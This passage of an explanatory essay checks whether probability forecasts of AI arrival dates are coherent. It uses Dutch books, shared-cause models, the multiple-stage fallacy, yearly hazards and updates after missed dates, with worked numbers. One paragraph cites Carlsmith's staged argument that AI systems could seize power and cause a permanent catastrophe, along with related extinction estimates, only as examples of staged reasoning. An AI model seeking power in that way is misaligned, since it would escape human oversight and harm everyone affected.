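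A bookmaker can turn the extra 20 points into a certain profit. She sells the colleague five tickets, each priced at his own probability for one statement, and each pays $1 if its statement comes true.

| The ticket pays $1 if | Price |
|---|---|
| The event happens on time | $0.60 |
| A missing capability makes it late | $0.20 |
| A shortage of training inputs makes it late | $0.15 |
| A slowdown makes it late | $0.15 |
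| The lag before use makes it late | $0.10 |
| Total | $1.20 |

He pays $1.20 for the tickets. If the event happens on time, he collects $1 on the first ticket only. If one of the four causes makes it late, he collects $1 on that cause's ticket only. Either way he loses 20 cents. Leaving out other causes doesn't help him, because if one of them makes the event late, no ticket pays and he loses the full $1.20.

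The size of the loss depends on how many tickets the bookmaker sells, so Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the guaranteed profit per dollar of the tickets' face value. Here the profit is 20 cents on $5, or 4 cents per dollar. They show that this figure equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Removing 20 points from five probabilities requires lowering at least one by 4 points or more. Lowering all five equally is the smallest repair by this measure, but not necessarily the right one. Rounding could explain a discrepancy of a point or two, but not one of 20 points.

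The forecaster with seven routes can gain or lose money on the same tickets, depending on how many routes block the event. At her prices, one ticket on the event and one on each route cost $0.60 + $0.97 = $1.57. If the event happens on time, or if a single route blocks it, she collects $1 and loses $0.57. If a war and a fall in funding would each have been enough to block it, two tickets pay and she gains $0.43. If three routes block it, she gains $1.43. Given her 60% chance that the event happens on time, she expects to break even if failures average about 2.4 winning tickets.

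A bookmaker could guarantee a profit from her only if her headline probability were outside the range that her other statements allow. At 80%, the bookmaker could sell her two tickets that each pay $1 if they win, one on the event for 80 cents and one on a missing capability for 25 cents. They can't both win, so she would spend $1.05 to collect at most $1. At 60%, no combination of bets on her headline and her seven routes guarantees a profit, even if that figure requires an implausible amount of overlap between the routes.

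## Allowing for shared causes and alternative paths

A recession in 2028 would frighten investors and lead chip makers to postpone new factories. The invented forecaster lists a fall in funding and a shortage of training inputs separately, but a single recession could block her event in both ways. A missing research idea can affect more entries. Suppose nobody has found a way for AI to learn on the job as a new employee does. The AI then loses track of long projects, needs more training data than developers have, and requires so much supervision that it costs employers more than workers do. These problems fall under three different entries on her list, and one discovery would solve them all.

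If her seven routes to failure are independent, they support a forecast of 34.7%, but she says 60%. Her best defence is that the routes share causes. Shared causes make failures more likely to happen together, which leaves more futures with no failure.

### Two kinds of world

To see how much a shared cause can add, suppose that the world is either easy or hard for AI developers, and nobody yet knows which. Every route is less likely to block the event in an easy world and more likely to block it in a hard one. Within each kind of world, the routes are independent. Then

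P(on time) = P(easy) × P(on time | easy) + P(hard) × P(on time | hard)

If 70% of possible worlds are easy and each blocking probability there is half her original figure, the probabilities in hard worlds must be high enough to keep her averages. A missing capability blocks in 12.5% of easy worlds, which accounts for 0.7 × 12.5 = 8.75 of her 25 percentage points. The other 16.25 points must come from the 30% of worlds that are hard, so it blocks in 16.25 ÷ 0.3 = 54.2% of those. The probabilities for the other six routes are also about 2.17 times her original figures in hard worlds.

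| Failure route | Her figure | Easy worlds | Hard worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | 25% | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| Training inputs | 15% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Funding | 10% | 5% | 21.7% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| War or supply shock | 7% | 3.5% | 15.2% |
| Lag before use | 15% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | 21.7% |
| Chance that nothing blocks | 34.7% | 60.3% | 7.3% |

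Each figure in the last row is the product of the chances of avoiding each route in that column. Weighting the two kinds of world gives 0.7 × 60.3% + 0.3 × 7.3% = 44.4%. The shared cause adds almost ten points without changing any of her seven estimates.

Her headline forecast of 60% matches the figure for easy worlds. She may have pictured an easy world when she gave it and forgotten the three-in-ten chance of a hard one.

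To get the overall figure up to 60%, she has to make the two kinds of world differ more.

| Share of easy worlds | Blocking probabilities in easy worlds | On time, easy worlds | On time, hard worlds | On time overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Half her figures | 60.3% | 7.3% | 44.4% |
| 70% | A sixth of her figures | 84.9% | 1.8% | 60% |
| 58% | Zero | 100% | 5% | 60% |

The last row shows the limiting case, in which nothing can block the event in an easy world. Even then, about 58% of worlds have to be easy for the total to reach 60%. She would have to believe that in more than half of all possible worlds no war, law, funding collapse or cause that nobody has thought of could make the AI late, and that in the rest it is almost certain to be late. The middle row still requires every route to be about 18 times as likely to block the event in a hard world as in an easy one. A missing idea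 could perhaps raise the research entries that much, but it's hard to see why it would do the same to the risk of war.

Even 44.4% may be too high. This model makes every pair of routes occur together about 1.6 times as often as they would by chance, although she has said that input shortages are no more common when a capability is missing. Legal slowdowns are probably rarer in hard worlds. If a slowdown blocks the early date in 18% of easy worlds and 8% of hard ones, which keeps her average of 15%, the result drops to 40.4%.

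She has better grounds for a different shared cause, time to spare. She estimated that, without disruption, AI was equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2030. A one-year delay, whatever its cause, matters only if AI is due in 2029. Suppose all six routes other than a missing capability are one-year delays. Each delay then blocks only a third of the on-time cases, so her entries of 15%, 10% and 7% correspond to delays with a 45%, 30% and 21% chance of happening. AI due in 2029 has only a 6.4% chance of avoiding all six. If the delays overlap so that developers lose at most one year in total, AI due in 2027 or 2028 still arrives on time, and the overall chance is 25% + 25% + 1.6%, or about 52%.

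That brings the overall chance most of the way to 60%, but only if the delays overlap. If they come one after another, two of them would make AI due in 2028 late, three would make AI due in 2027 late, and the overall chance would fall to about 25%. Her list has no entry for delays that would make the forecast fail only in combination. She should therefore ask whether a slump and a chip shortage would make developers lose the same year or two different ones.

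### The multiple-stage fallacy

Arguments that multiply seven chances of avoiding failure have a bad reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, named this style of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that must all succeed, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that people can do this to almost any claim, including claims about events that later happen.

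Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He described six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an opening free-for-all to an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) excerpts Silver's explanation that the number follows from a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six 50% chances together gives 1.56%, which rounds to 2%.

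Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove the 2% estimate wrong, since unlikely things happen. Yudkowsky's better evidence is from late March 2016, when Trump had survived four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, compared with 75% in prediction markets.

Yudkowsky blames such errors on three faults. People multiply in their current probability for a late stage, when they should use the probability they would give it after seeing every earlier stage succeed. They treat stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages always lowers the product. A sceptic with a motive will also be tempted to lengthen the list. The market's 75% in March required something like an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. A forecaster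 who gave those two numbers without a market price to cite might have looked overconfident.

Silver knew that later probabilities depend on earlier results. Yudkowsky argues that knowing this doesn't help enough, because people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. A simple model with two possibilities shows how large the change should be. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage.

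| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in August 2015 | 20% | 80% | |
| Survives any one stage | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Survives all six | 53% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Probability after four successes | 86% | 14% | |
| Survives the last two | 81% | 16% | 72% |

In August, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage, as Silver assumed. But passing the first four is strong evidence that the candidate is strong, so the chance of then passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure, and the chance of passing all six is seven times Silver's. These inputs are invented, and many other pairs would fit about as well, so they aren't evidence about Trump. They do show that ignoring the connection between stages can by itself produce an error this large.

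Silver later settled on a similar number. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his view that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that Silver would have published the new range if Trump had lost, and thought it was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. That criticism seems fair, and the March market price is better evidence against the method than Silver's revised estimate.

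The forecaster made the same mistake when she applied the chain rule to her list and left "anything else" at 10%, its overall figure. If she believes the world is either easy or hard, the fact that six routes haven't blocked raises the probability of the easy world from 70% to 94%. The chance that something else blocks then falls to about 6%, and the figure for the lag before use falls from 15% to 9.5% for the same reason. With all seven answers adjusted, the chain rule gives 44.4%, the same as the two-world calculation, because both use the same beliefs.

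### How far the objection goes

Multiplying the stage probabilities is still valid. The chain rule is a theorem, so anyone who rejects its result has to reject at least one of the numbers that went into it. The errors are treating an optional step as necessary and estimating the probabilities of later steps without accounting for what earlier successes would reveal. Someone who skips the stages and estimates the outcome directly can make the same mistakes, which are harder to see in a single number.

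Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method, which he had used in a post that Yudkowsky called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional. For example, he estimated the chance of his cryonics company going out of business on the assumption that society had not collapsed first. He says he also looked for alternative paths and found none that mattered, putting physical revival without a computer simulation at under 0.1%. He denies being a motivated sceptic, because he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up. But he concedes that imagined successes are hard to learn from, and that his first version had so many entries for "other" causes that together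 they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman also points out that two alleged failures, Silver's and his own, are too little evidence to condemn a method, so he looks for a larger test. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and paying, by estimating each step and multiplying. In his experience, the results are imperfect but much better than guesses at the overall rate. This shows that multiplying can work, though businesses use it under easier conditions than the forecaster does. A business can get a conditional probability directly by counting how many of the people who opened an account went on to pay. The forecaster has no comparable set of cases in which AI research succeeded, and so can't count how often funds then ran short.

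The largest body of examples comes from arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the claim that AI systems will seize power and cause a permanent catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. He lists much the same biases as Yudkowsky and tries to reduce them by restating the argument with three premises, though he adds that using very few premises can also mislead by hiding how many things have to be true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put his own numbers into the shorter version and got 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. Carlsmith's answer was about 5%, so a staged argument evidently need not give a low result. Most of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI, although Soares suspects that the format lowered his own estimate slightly.

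Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach a 2.6% risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control, and said that each was conditional on the others. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that saying so is not enough. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, given that it survived the years before. Each year sounds safe, but together the figures imply a 63% chance of extinction. The error is in the later years, because people who have lived alongside such AI until 2092 have probably learned to control it, so their risk in 2093 should be far below 1%. Here the staged argument makes disaster look too likely, as a long list of failure routes also can.

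*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) attributes most of the trouble to poor conditioning rather than to alternative paths. It accepts that Carlsmith's argument leaves out some ways for the catastrophe to happen, but thinks they deserve little probability. The bigger problem, in its view, is that one background belief influences many answers. Someone who expects powerful incentives to override caution will give high probabilities both to companies building dangerous AI and to their releasing it. If the first prediction turns out to be wrong, they should revise the background belief and therefore the second answer too, but people tend to correct only the first.

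The author tested this on the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his six premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, the correlation was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher one to the other. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

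The author warns readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. The author also had to leave out one reviewer and, where another had combined several premises, split them by assumption. The author wonders whether the result would have gone into the post if it had pointed the other way. Correlation between reviewers shows that some people are generally more pessimistic than others, which fits the idea of shared background beliefs, but it can't show whether any one reviewer failed to take those beliefs into account. The Trump example is more persuasive because the market price records what people believed after the early stages had succeeded.

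The post also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the correlations. People often work out a staged estimate because somebody disagrees with them. If the first three stages go the way that person expected, this is a reason to trust them about the fourth, even without understanding why they were right. The forecaster's critic, who thinks 2029 is impossible, should apply this when imagining that research, chips and funding have all held up, because the optimists would then have been right three times in a row.

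### Adding alternative paths to the formula

Carlsmith describes his own estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. The same goes for any product of supposedly necessary steps, including the sceptical 2043 forecast. The full formula has a second term:

P(on time) = P(every step succeeds) + P(some step fails) × P(on time | some step fails)

The last factor is the chance that the event happens by the deadline through an alternative path if the steps fail. If that chance is zero, the steps were necessary. If the steps give a 44.4% chance and an alternative path works in 10% of the remaining cases, the total is 44.4% + 5.6% = 50%.

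To bring the forecaster to 60%, alternative paths would have to rescue 39% of failures if she starts from independent routes at 34.7%, or 28% if she starts from 44.4%. The two-world model makes this harder, because half of the failures happen in hard worlds, where a substitute for the missing step is probably hard to find too. If no rescue works there, alternative paths would have to rescue 56% of the failures in easy worlds to reach 28% overall.

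She should also avoid counting the same workaround twice. Her blocking probabilities should already allow for ways around each problem. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI still can't keep track of a project lasting months, and a one-in-four chance that, if so, employers work around this in time by splitting projects into short tasks. The blocking probability is then 1/3 × 3/4 = 25%. If she reached her 25% this way, the second term of the formula should leave the workaround out. If she wrote down only the chance that the capability would be missing, she should account for the workaround either by lowering that entry or through the second term.

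### The same check on a low forecast

So far the check has tested only forecasts of an early date. It applies equally to someone who gives the event a low headline probability, who must also have a probability for each way the event could happen. If any of those is higher than the headline probability, the forecast contradicts itself.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, use this against Silver. The Republican race began with 17 candidates, and each needed to attract attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. The reasoning that gave Trump 2% would also give each of the others about 2%. Those chances add up to about 34%, although the party was almost certain to nominate one of the 17. An equal split would have given each about 6%, and Trump was leading in the polls. Silver could answer that party leaders would have helped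 some candidates over obstacles that they put in front of Trump. But he would then need to say which candidates had the missing probability, and show that their chances held up against the same kind of list.

A critic added up the forecaster's seven entries and concluded that her event has a 3% chance. Asked about separate paths to the event by the end of 2029, the same critic gives 12% to enlarging and refining today's systems, 6% to a new research idea, and 8% to a speed-up from AI that does AI research. Each estimate is for the whole event, with funding, law and war already taken into account. The overall chance must then be at least 12%, the largest of the three, so 3% can't be right. If the list of paths is complete, the overall chance can't be above 26%, the sum of the three, and if the paths are also independent, it is 24%. Shared causes pull the figure back towards 12%, because in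 a hard world all three paths are likely to fail together.

Carlsmith did something similar by writing a second version of his argument with premises leading to a good outcome, and he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across both versions. This exercise has the same weakness as the forecaster's list of failures, because naming more paths to success can make success seem likelier than it is. Still, a critic who can't bring the three answers below 3% has no basis for a headline estimate of 3%, however many possible failures they list.

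## Comparing forecasts for several dates

The hypothetical forecaster gives her event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2029. Suppose she also gives it a 70% chance by the end of 2031. These numbers imply that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2029, it has a 25% chance of happening in the next two years. She may not believe that figure when she sees it.

### Later dates can't be less likely

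If the AI she has in mind goes on sale by the end of 2029, it has also gone on sale by the end of 2031, so her probability for the later date must be at least as high. Paleka and colleagues test language models on the general rule that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies a similar rule to quantities. For example, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next.

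The rule covers claims that an event has happened by a given date, because such a claim stays true once the event happens. If her claim were instead that employers can buy the AI on the last day of a given year, a ban in 2030 could make the claim less likely to be true for 2031 than for 2029.

A pair of forecasts can obey the rule and still make little sense. During the Syrian civil war, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked some forecasters how likely the Assad government was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. Together, those answers imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records, gave 15% and 24%, which implies about 11% for the second period. Ordinary forecasters did better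 than this on other questions, but the example shows how easily people can ignore a deadline when they see only one.

### The yearly hazard

The hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If a forecaster gives probability F₁ to one date and F₂ to a date n years later, the average yearly hazard between them is

hazard = 1 − ((1 − F₂) ÷ (1 − F₁))^(1/n)

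The forecaster expects that in 40 of 100 possible futures the event will not have happened by the end of 2029, and that in 30 it will not have happened by the end of 2031. Three-quarters of the futures without the event at the end of 2029 therefore get through the next two years without it. The square root of 0.75 is 0.866, so the hazard over those two years is 13.4% a year. The same calculation, using a cube root, gives 26.3% a year for the three years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029.

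She therefore expects the yearly chance to halve after 2029. She may have a reason, such as Abram's view that investment in computing can't keep growing at its current rate. Without one, she should be uneasy about the two forecasts, because a steady yearly chance of 26.3% would give 78% by the end of 2031.

Hazards, the yearly chance of the event given that it hasn't happened yet, are easier to compare than the number of percentage points in each period. *broad timelines* divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The drop from 35% to 13% is partly because there is only a 37% chance that the event hasn't happened by the start of the third term. The hazard falls less sharply, from about 15% a year to about 10%.

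### Falling and rising hazards

Repeated failure is often a reason to lower the hazard. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model that Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each year without AGI is evidence that the chance is small. How much the estimate falls depends on how firmly the forecaster held it. After 100 failures, an initial estimate of 1 in 100 could fall to 1 in 200, or only to 1 in 110 if the forecaster was much surer of it.

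Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system as a trial, instead of each year. Fast growth in computing power then fits more trials into a year and raises the hazard. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years and 15% with computing power. Both figures date from 2021 and use little information about AI itself, so the gap between them is more useful now than either number.

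The hazard can also rise while the forecaster becomes less confident that the event will ever happen. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running. If it is, a bus will come before midnight, and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals.

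| Time, with no bus yet | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

Similarly, a forecaster may think that larger versions of today's systems will succeed by 2031 or not at all. Each year without success then makes eventual success less likely, but it can make success in the next year more likely, until the 2031 deadline passes.

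### A dip in Ajeya Cotra's forecast

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, published new personal estimates for transformative AI. She gave it about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She also wrote that her probability would climb from 10% by roughly 2026 to 60% by 2050. A commenter found the pattern "really weird" because it puts 10 percentage points before 2026, 5 in the next four years and 20 in the six after that.

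| Period | Points added | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | 10 | 3.0% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 2.2% |

The hazard halves in 2026 and then triples in 2030. The commenter suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028, since Cotra seemed to have thought less about that figure than the others. Another reader suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%, which gives hazards of 1.5%, 2.7% and 4.4%. Cotra had warned that her numbers were volatile, so a small correction like this would hardly have changed her view.

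But a third reader pointed out that the dip could be real. If growth in computing power hit its limits around 2026, the years before then would have offered an unusually good chance of success. This is a reasonable defence of the fall in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the hazard rises again in 2030.

Davidson's second kind of trial is a 1% increase in computing power. Suppose each trial has the same chance of producing transformative AI, and computing power doubles every year from 2026 to 2030. Matching Cotra's hazards would then require computing power to have grown a little over fourfold a year before 2026, which is close to the actual growth in the largest training runs. From 2030 to 2036, it would have to grow almost ninefold a year, or more than 400,000-fold in total. If failed trials also lowered the chance per trial, it would have to grow even faster.

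Defending the dip therefore requires a second cause that raises the hazard after 2030. One candidate is AI that does much of the work of AI research, which Cotra gave as a main reason for her shorter timelines. But such AI would have to be unlikely to arrive before 2030 and fairly likely soon after. Defending the dip also requires confidence about when growth will slow. If the slowdown could start in 2025, 2028 or 2032, averaging over those dates removes most of the dip.

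The later fall, from 6.3% to 2.2% in 2040, is easier to defend because it doesn't require a recovery afterwards. When a critic questioned it, Cotra replied that the spending boom couldn't last without transformative AI, and that slower growth in spending would make the probability rise more slowly. The critic still thought the fall too sharp, because Cotra would have to be quite sure that growth slows right around 2040.

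### Moving the deadline by two years

The hazards implied by the forecaster's headline forecasts should also match her list of failure routes. To check this, she has to go through the list again with the end of 2031 as the deadline.

The effect of a delay shrinks quickly for later forecast dates, as the example of a one-year chip shortage showed. The lag between a working system and one that employers can afford also shrinks, because developers have two more years to cut the price.

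The risk from a missing idea falls much more slowly as the forecast date moves later. Suppose that 10 of her 25 points for a missing capability represent research that would finish in 2030, and the other 15 represent an idea that nobody has had yet. Allowing two more years removes the first 10 points. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone finds the idea and turns it into a product by the end of 2031, the other 15 points fall only to 13.5.

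A later deadline could make a slowdown more or less likely to cause failure. A single three-month pause would matter less, but developers who lose three months every year will have lost nine months by the end of 2029 and fifteen by the end of 2031. A law that bans the product could make the forecasts for both dates fail. An individual entry can rise with a later deadline, because a law passed in 2030 comes too late to affect the earlier one, but the overall probability of failure can't rise.

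Her new list might look like this.

| Failure route | Blocks end of 2029 | Blocks end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | 25% | 14% |
| Training inputs | 15% | 2% |
| Funding | 10% | 4% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 8% |
| War or supply shock | 7% | 3% |
| Lag before use | 15% | 4% |
| Anything else | 10% | 6% |
| On time, if the routes are independent | 35% | 65% |
| On time, according to her headlines | 60% | 70% |

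Her list and her headlines nearly match for 2031, so almost all of the difference between them is in the years before 2030. Her headlines imply that the annual hazard falls from 26% to 13% after 2029, while her list implies that it rises from 13% to 27%.

The rise makes sense for a list made up mostly of delays. If a delay makes the AI miss a deadline, it often arrives soon afterwards, so the next two years should be unusually promising. If she expects the hazard to fall instead, most of her late futures must involve something that lasts, such as a missing idea or a long retreat by investors, and her list should give more weight to such causes. A forecaster who copies all seven entries from 2029 to 2031 unchanged makes a different mistake, because she treats a chip shortage as permanent.

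### After a missed date

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the current approach to AI works. If it works, she gives it an 80% chance of producing the AI by her date. If it doesn't, she gives some other approach a 2% chance. Her headline probability is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 56.6%

Under her original forecast, there was a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance that the current approach would work but be late, and a 43.4% chance that the AI would not arrive by the date. If the date passes without the AI, her confidence in the approach should therefore fall to 14 ÷ 43.4, or about 32%.

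If she moves the date three years later, she should lower her forecast from 56.6% to about 27%, assuming a working approach still has an 80% chance of delivering by the new date. Even if a working approach were certain to deliver by then, the forecast would be only 34%. A second miss, with the same 80% and 2%, would lower her confidence in the approach to 9%.

Many people resist this kind of update. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the bus problem and a similar one about a letter that may be in a desk, and none worked out the right probabilities. In about a third of the 122 answers, students assumed that the overall chance stayed the same however long the search had failed. One wrote of the letter that the probability "is 80%, and that's it!" A forecaster who repeats 56.6% after each miss makes the same assumption.

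How much she updates depends on how strongly she expected success by the date. In each row below, she starts with 70% confidence in the approach and gives other approaches a 2% chance.

| Chance of delivering by the date, if the approach works | Headline before the date | Confidence in the approach after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 32% |
| 50% | 36% | 54% |
| 30% | 22% | 63% |

Someone who gave only a 22% chance of the event happening by the early date can move her forecast later without changing much else, because she expected the date to pass without it. A forecaster who was confident in the early date would have much more to revise.

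She may have a good explanation for the miss. If a chip shortage in 2028 delayed developers by a year, it might have lowered a working approach's chance of delivering by her date from 80% to 30%. That puts her in the last row, and she could reasonably give the new date about 51%. But she needs evidence of the shortage other than the missed date. If she explains every miss with a new delay, she probably underestimated the chance of delays at the start.

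New evidence can also justify moving a date before it has passed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved the probability of full automation of AI research within three years, based on the progress seen that year. Lifland similarly moved the dates in the *AI 2027* model after finding faults in it. In both cases, readers can examine the reason for the change and disagree with it.

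Sometimes a forecast date seems to move because the later forecast is about a different event. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes two predictions by Amodei. In 2023, he said that AI that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. He later predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. The second event is far more demanding, so the later date doesn't show that he ignored a failed prediction.

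Anthropic gave a similar date in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, and proposes counting the prediction as false if AI still obviously falls short of Anthropic's description at the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so the post assumes about 50%. It argues that one miss at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind too much, but that people who made the prediction should admit the miss and update their views.

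If a reader starts out trusting the two forecasts equally, a miss should lower their trust in Anthropic's forecast from 50% to about 35%, because a miss has a probability of 50% under Anthropic's forecast and 94% under Redwood's. A success should raise that trust to about 89%.

Readers can start checking Anthropic's forecast before July 2027. Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that Anthropic's view would probably require, including AI that makes research engineers about five times as productive by September 2026 and almost fully automates their work by December. Redwood inferred these milestones, so missing one would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's date than missing a milestone Anthropic had set itself.

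## Deciding which number to revise

The hypothetical forecaster gives her event a 60% chance by the end of 2029, but her seven failure routes support roughly 35% to 45%. She can see from the arithmetic that the two estimates fit badly, but not which one to change. The 60% figure may be too high, her blocking probabilities may be too high, or the routes may coincide much more often than she assumed. She needs evidence from outside the calculation to choose between these explanations.

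### What would justify each change

Lowering the headline to about 40% makes sense if she has better grounds for the list than for the headline. She based some of the list's entries on things she can point to, such as the weeks developers lost in 2026. She should lower the 60% if it was a feeling she had after reading about an impressive new model, if the list includes a cause she had forgotten when she made that estimate, or if she usually pictures a single thing going wrong when she imagines the AI arriving late. But a headline can have evidence of its own. In March 2016, the prediction markets' 75% for Trump was a better guide than the 25% that came from multiplying stages.

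She could instead halve every blocking probability, which gives 60% if the routes are independent. Her list may overstate the chance of failure, since people tend to give failure a higher total probability when they split it into named causes. Her 7% for war also looks too high, since the blocking probability for a war came to about 3%. But correcting that entry raises the result for independent routes only from 34.7% to 36.2%. To reach 60%, she would have to find errors of similar size in nearly every entry.

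The largest entry is the hardest to halve. Her 25% for a missing capability follows from her view that, without disruption, the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. To get 12.5%, she would have to move the end of that range to early June 2030. She might do that if she saw good research results, but the psychology of lists gives her no reason to expect faster research.

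A forecaster who keeps both the headline and the list has to justify the overlap, an average of 2.4 causes per late future, each enough to make the project late on its own. If reviews of comparable late projects typically found two or three problems that would each have caused the delay, this much overlap would be normal. Such reviews may be hard to find, because people tend to stop looking once they have one adequate explanation.

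She can also combine partial changes. Suppose she ends the undisrupted range in June 2030 and assumes that all other delays overlap, so that developers never lose more than a year. AI due in 2027 or 2028 can then lose a year and still arrive in time, and those dates now account for 58.3% of the possibilities. AI due in 2029 arrives in time if nothing delays it, which adds 1.9%, for a total of 60%. Each change is defensible on its own, but it should worry her that she found the pair by looking for changes that give 60%.

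### Moving every number a little

A mechanical rule avoids the choice by moving all the numbers the least distance that makes them coherent. A philosophy blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), credits the method to Osherson and Vardi (2006) and calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation".

The rule doesn't require the forecaster to change her numbers, because they are coherent, though only if the causes of failure overlap implausibly often. It does apply to her colleague, who gives 60% to success and 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% to four mutually exclusive causes of failure. These add up to 120%, so they have to be cut by a total of 20 points.

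The usual measure of distance is the sum of the squared changes. Taking all 20 points from the headline gives 0.2² = 0.04, while taking 4 points from each of the five numbers gives 5 × 0.04² = 0.008, the lowest possible total. The repaired forecast is 56% for success and 16%, 11%, 11% and 6% for the four causes.

This repair improves his score whatever happens. The Brier score penalizes each probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. These are the totals for his five statements:

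| What happens | Penalty before | Penalty after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is on time | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.008 |
| A missing capability makes it late | 1.055 | 1.047 | 0.008 |
| Training inputs or a slowdown make it late | 1.155 | 1.147 | 0.008 |
| The lag before use makes it late | 1.255 | 1.247 | 0.008 |
| Some other cause makes it late | 0.455 | 0.367 | 0.088 |

The gain of 0.008 equals the squared distance that the numbers moved. The gain is larger in the last row because all five statements are false there, so lowering any of their numbers helps.

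De Finetti showed that this works for every incoherent forecast under the squared-error score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to a much wider class of scores. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and no forecast improves on a coherent one in this way. The proof treats a forecast as a point in a space with one dimension for each statement. Each possible outcome is also a point, with coordinates that are all ones and zeros, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those points. An incoherent forecast lies outside that region, and moving it to the nearest point in the region brings it closer to every outcome.

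The theorem covers "proper" scores, under which people expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes an event is 60% likely. Under the squared-error score, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she announces 60% and 0.2425 if she announces 65%. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, she would expect 0.48 for announcing 60% and 0.47 for 65%, so she could lower her expected penalty by exaggerating.

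The guarantee applies only to the five numbers taken together. If the AI arrives on time, the penalty on the colleague's headline alone still rises from 0.16 to 0.194. The guaranteed gain is also much smaller than what he could gain by finding the number that is wrong. If he lowers only the headline, to 40%, his penalty falls by 0.2 if the AI is late and rises by 0.2 if it is on time. That change is 25 times the guaranteed gain, so he would do better to spend his effort deciding which number to distrust.

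### Weighting by confidence

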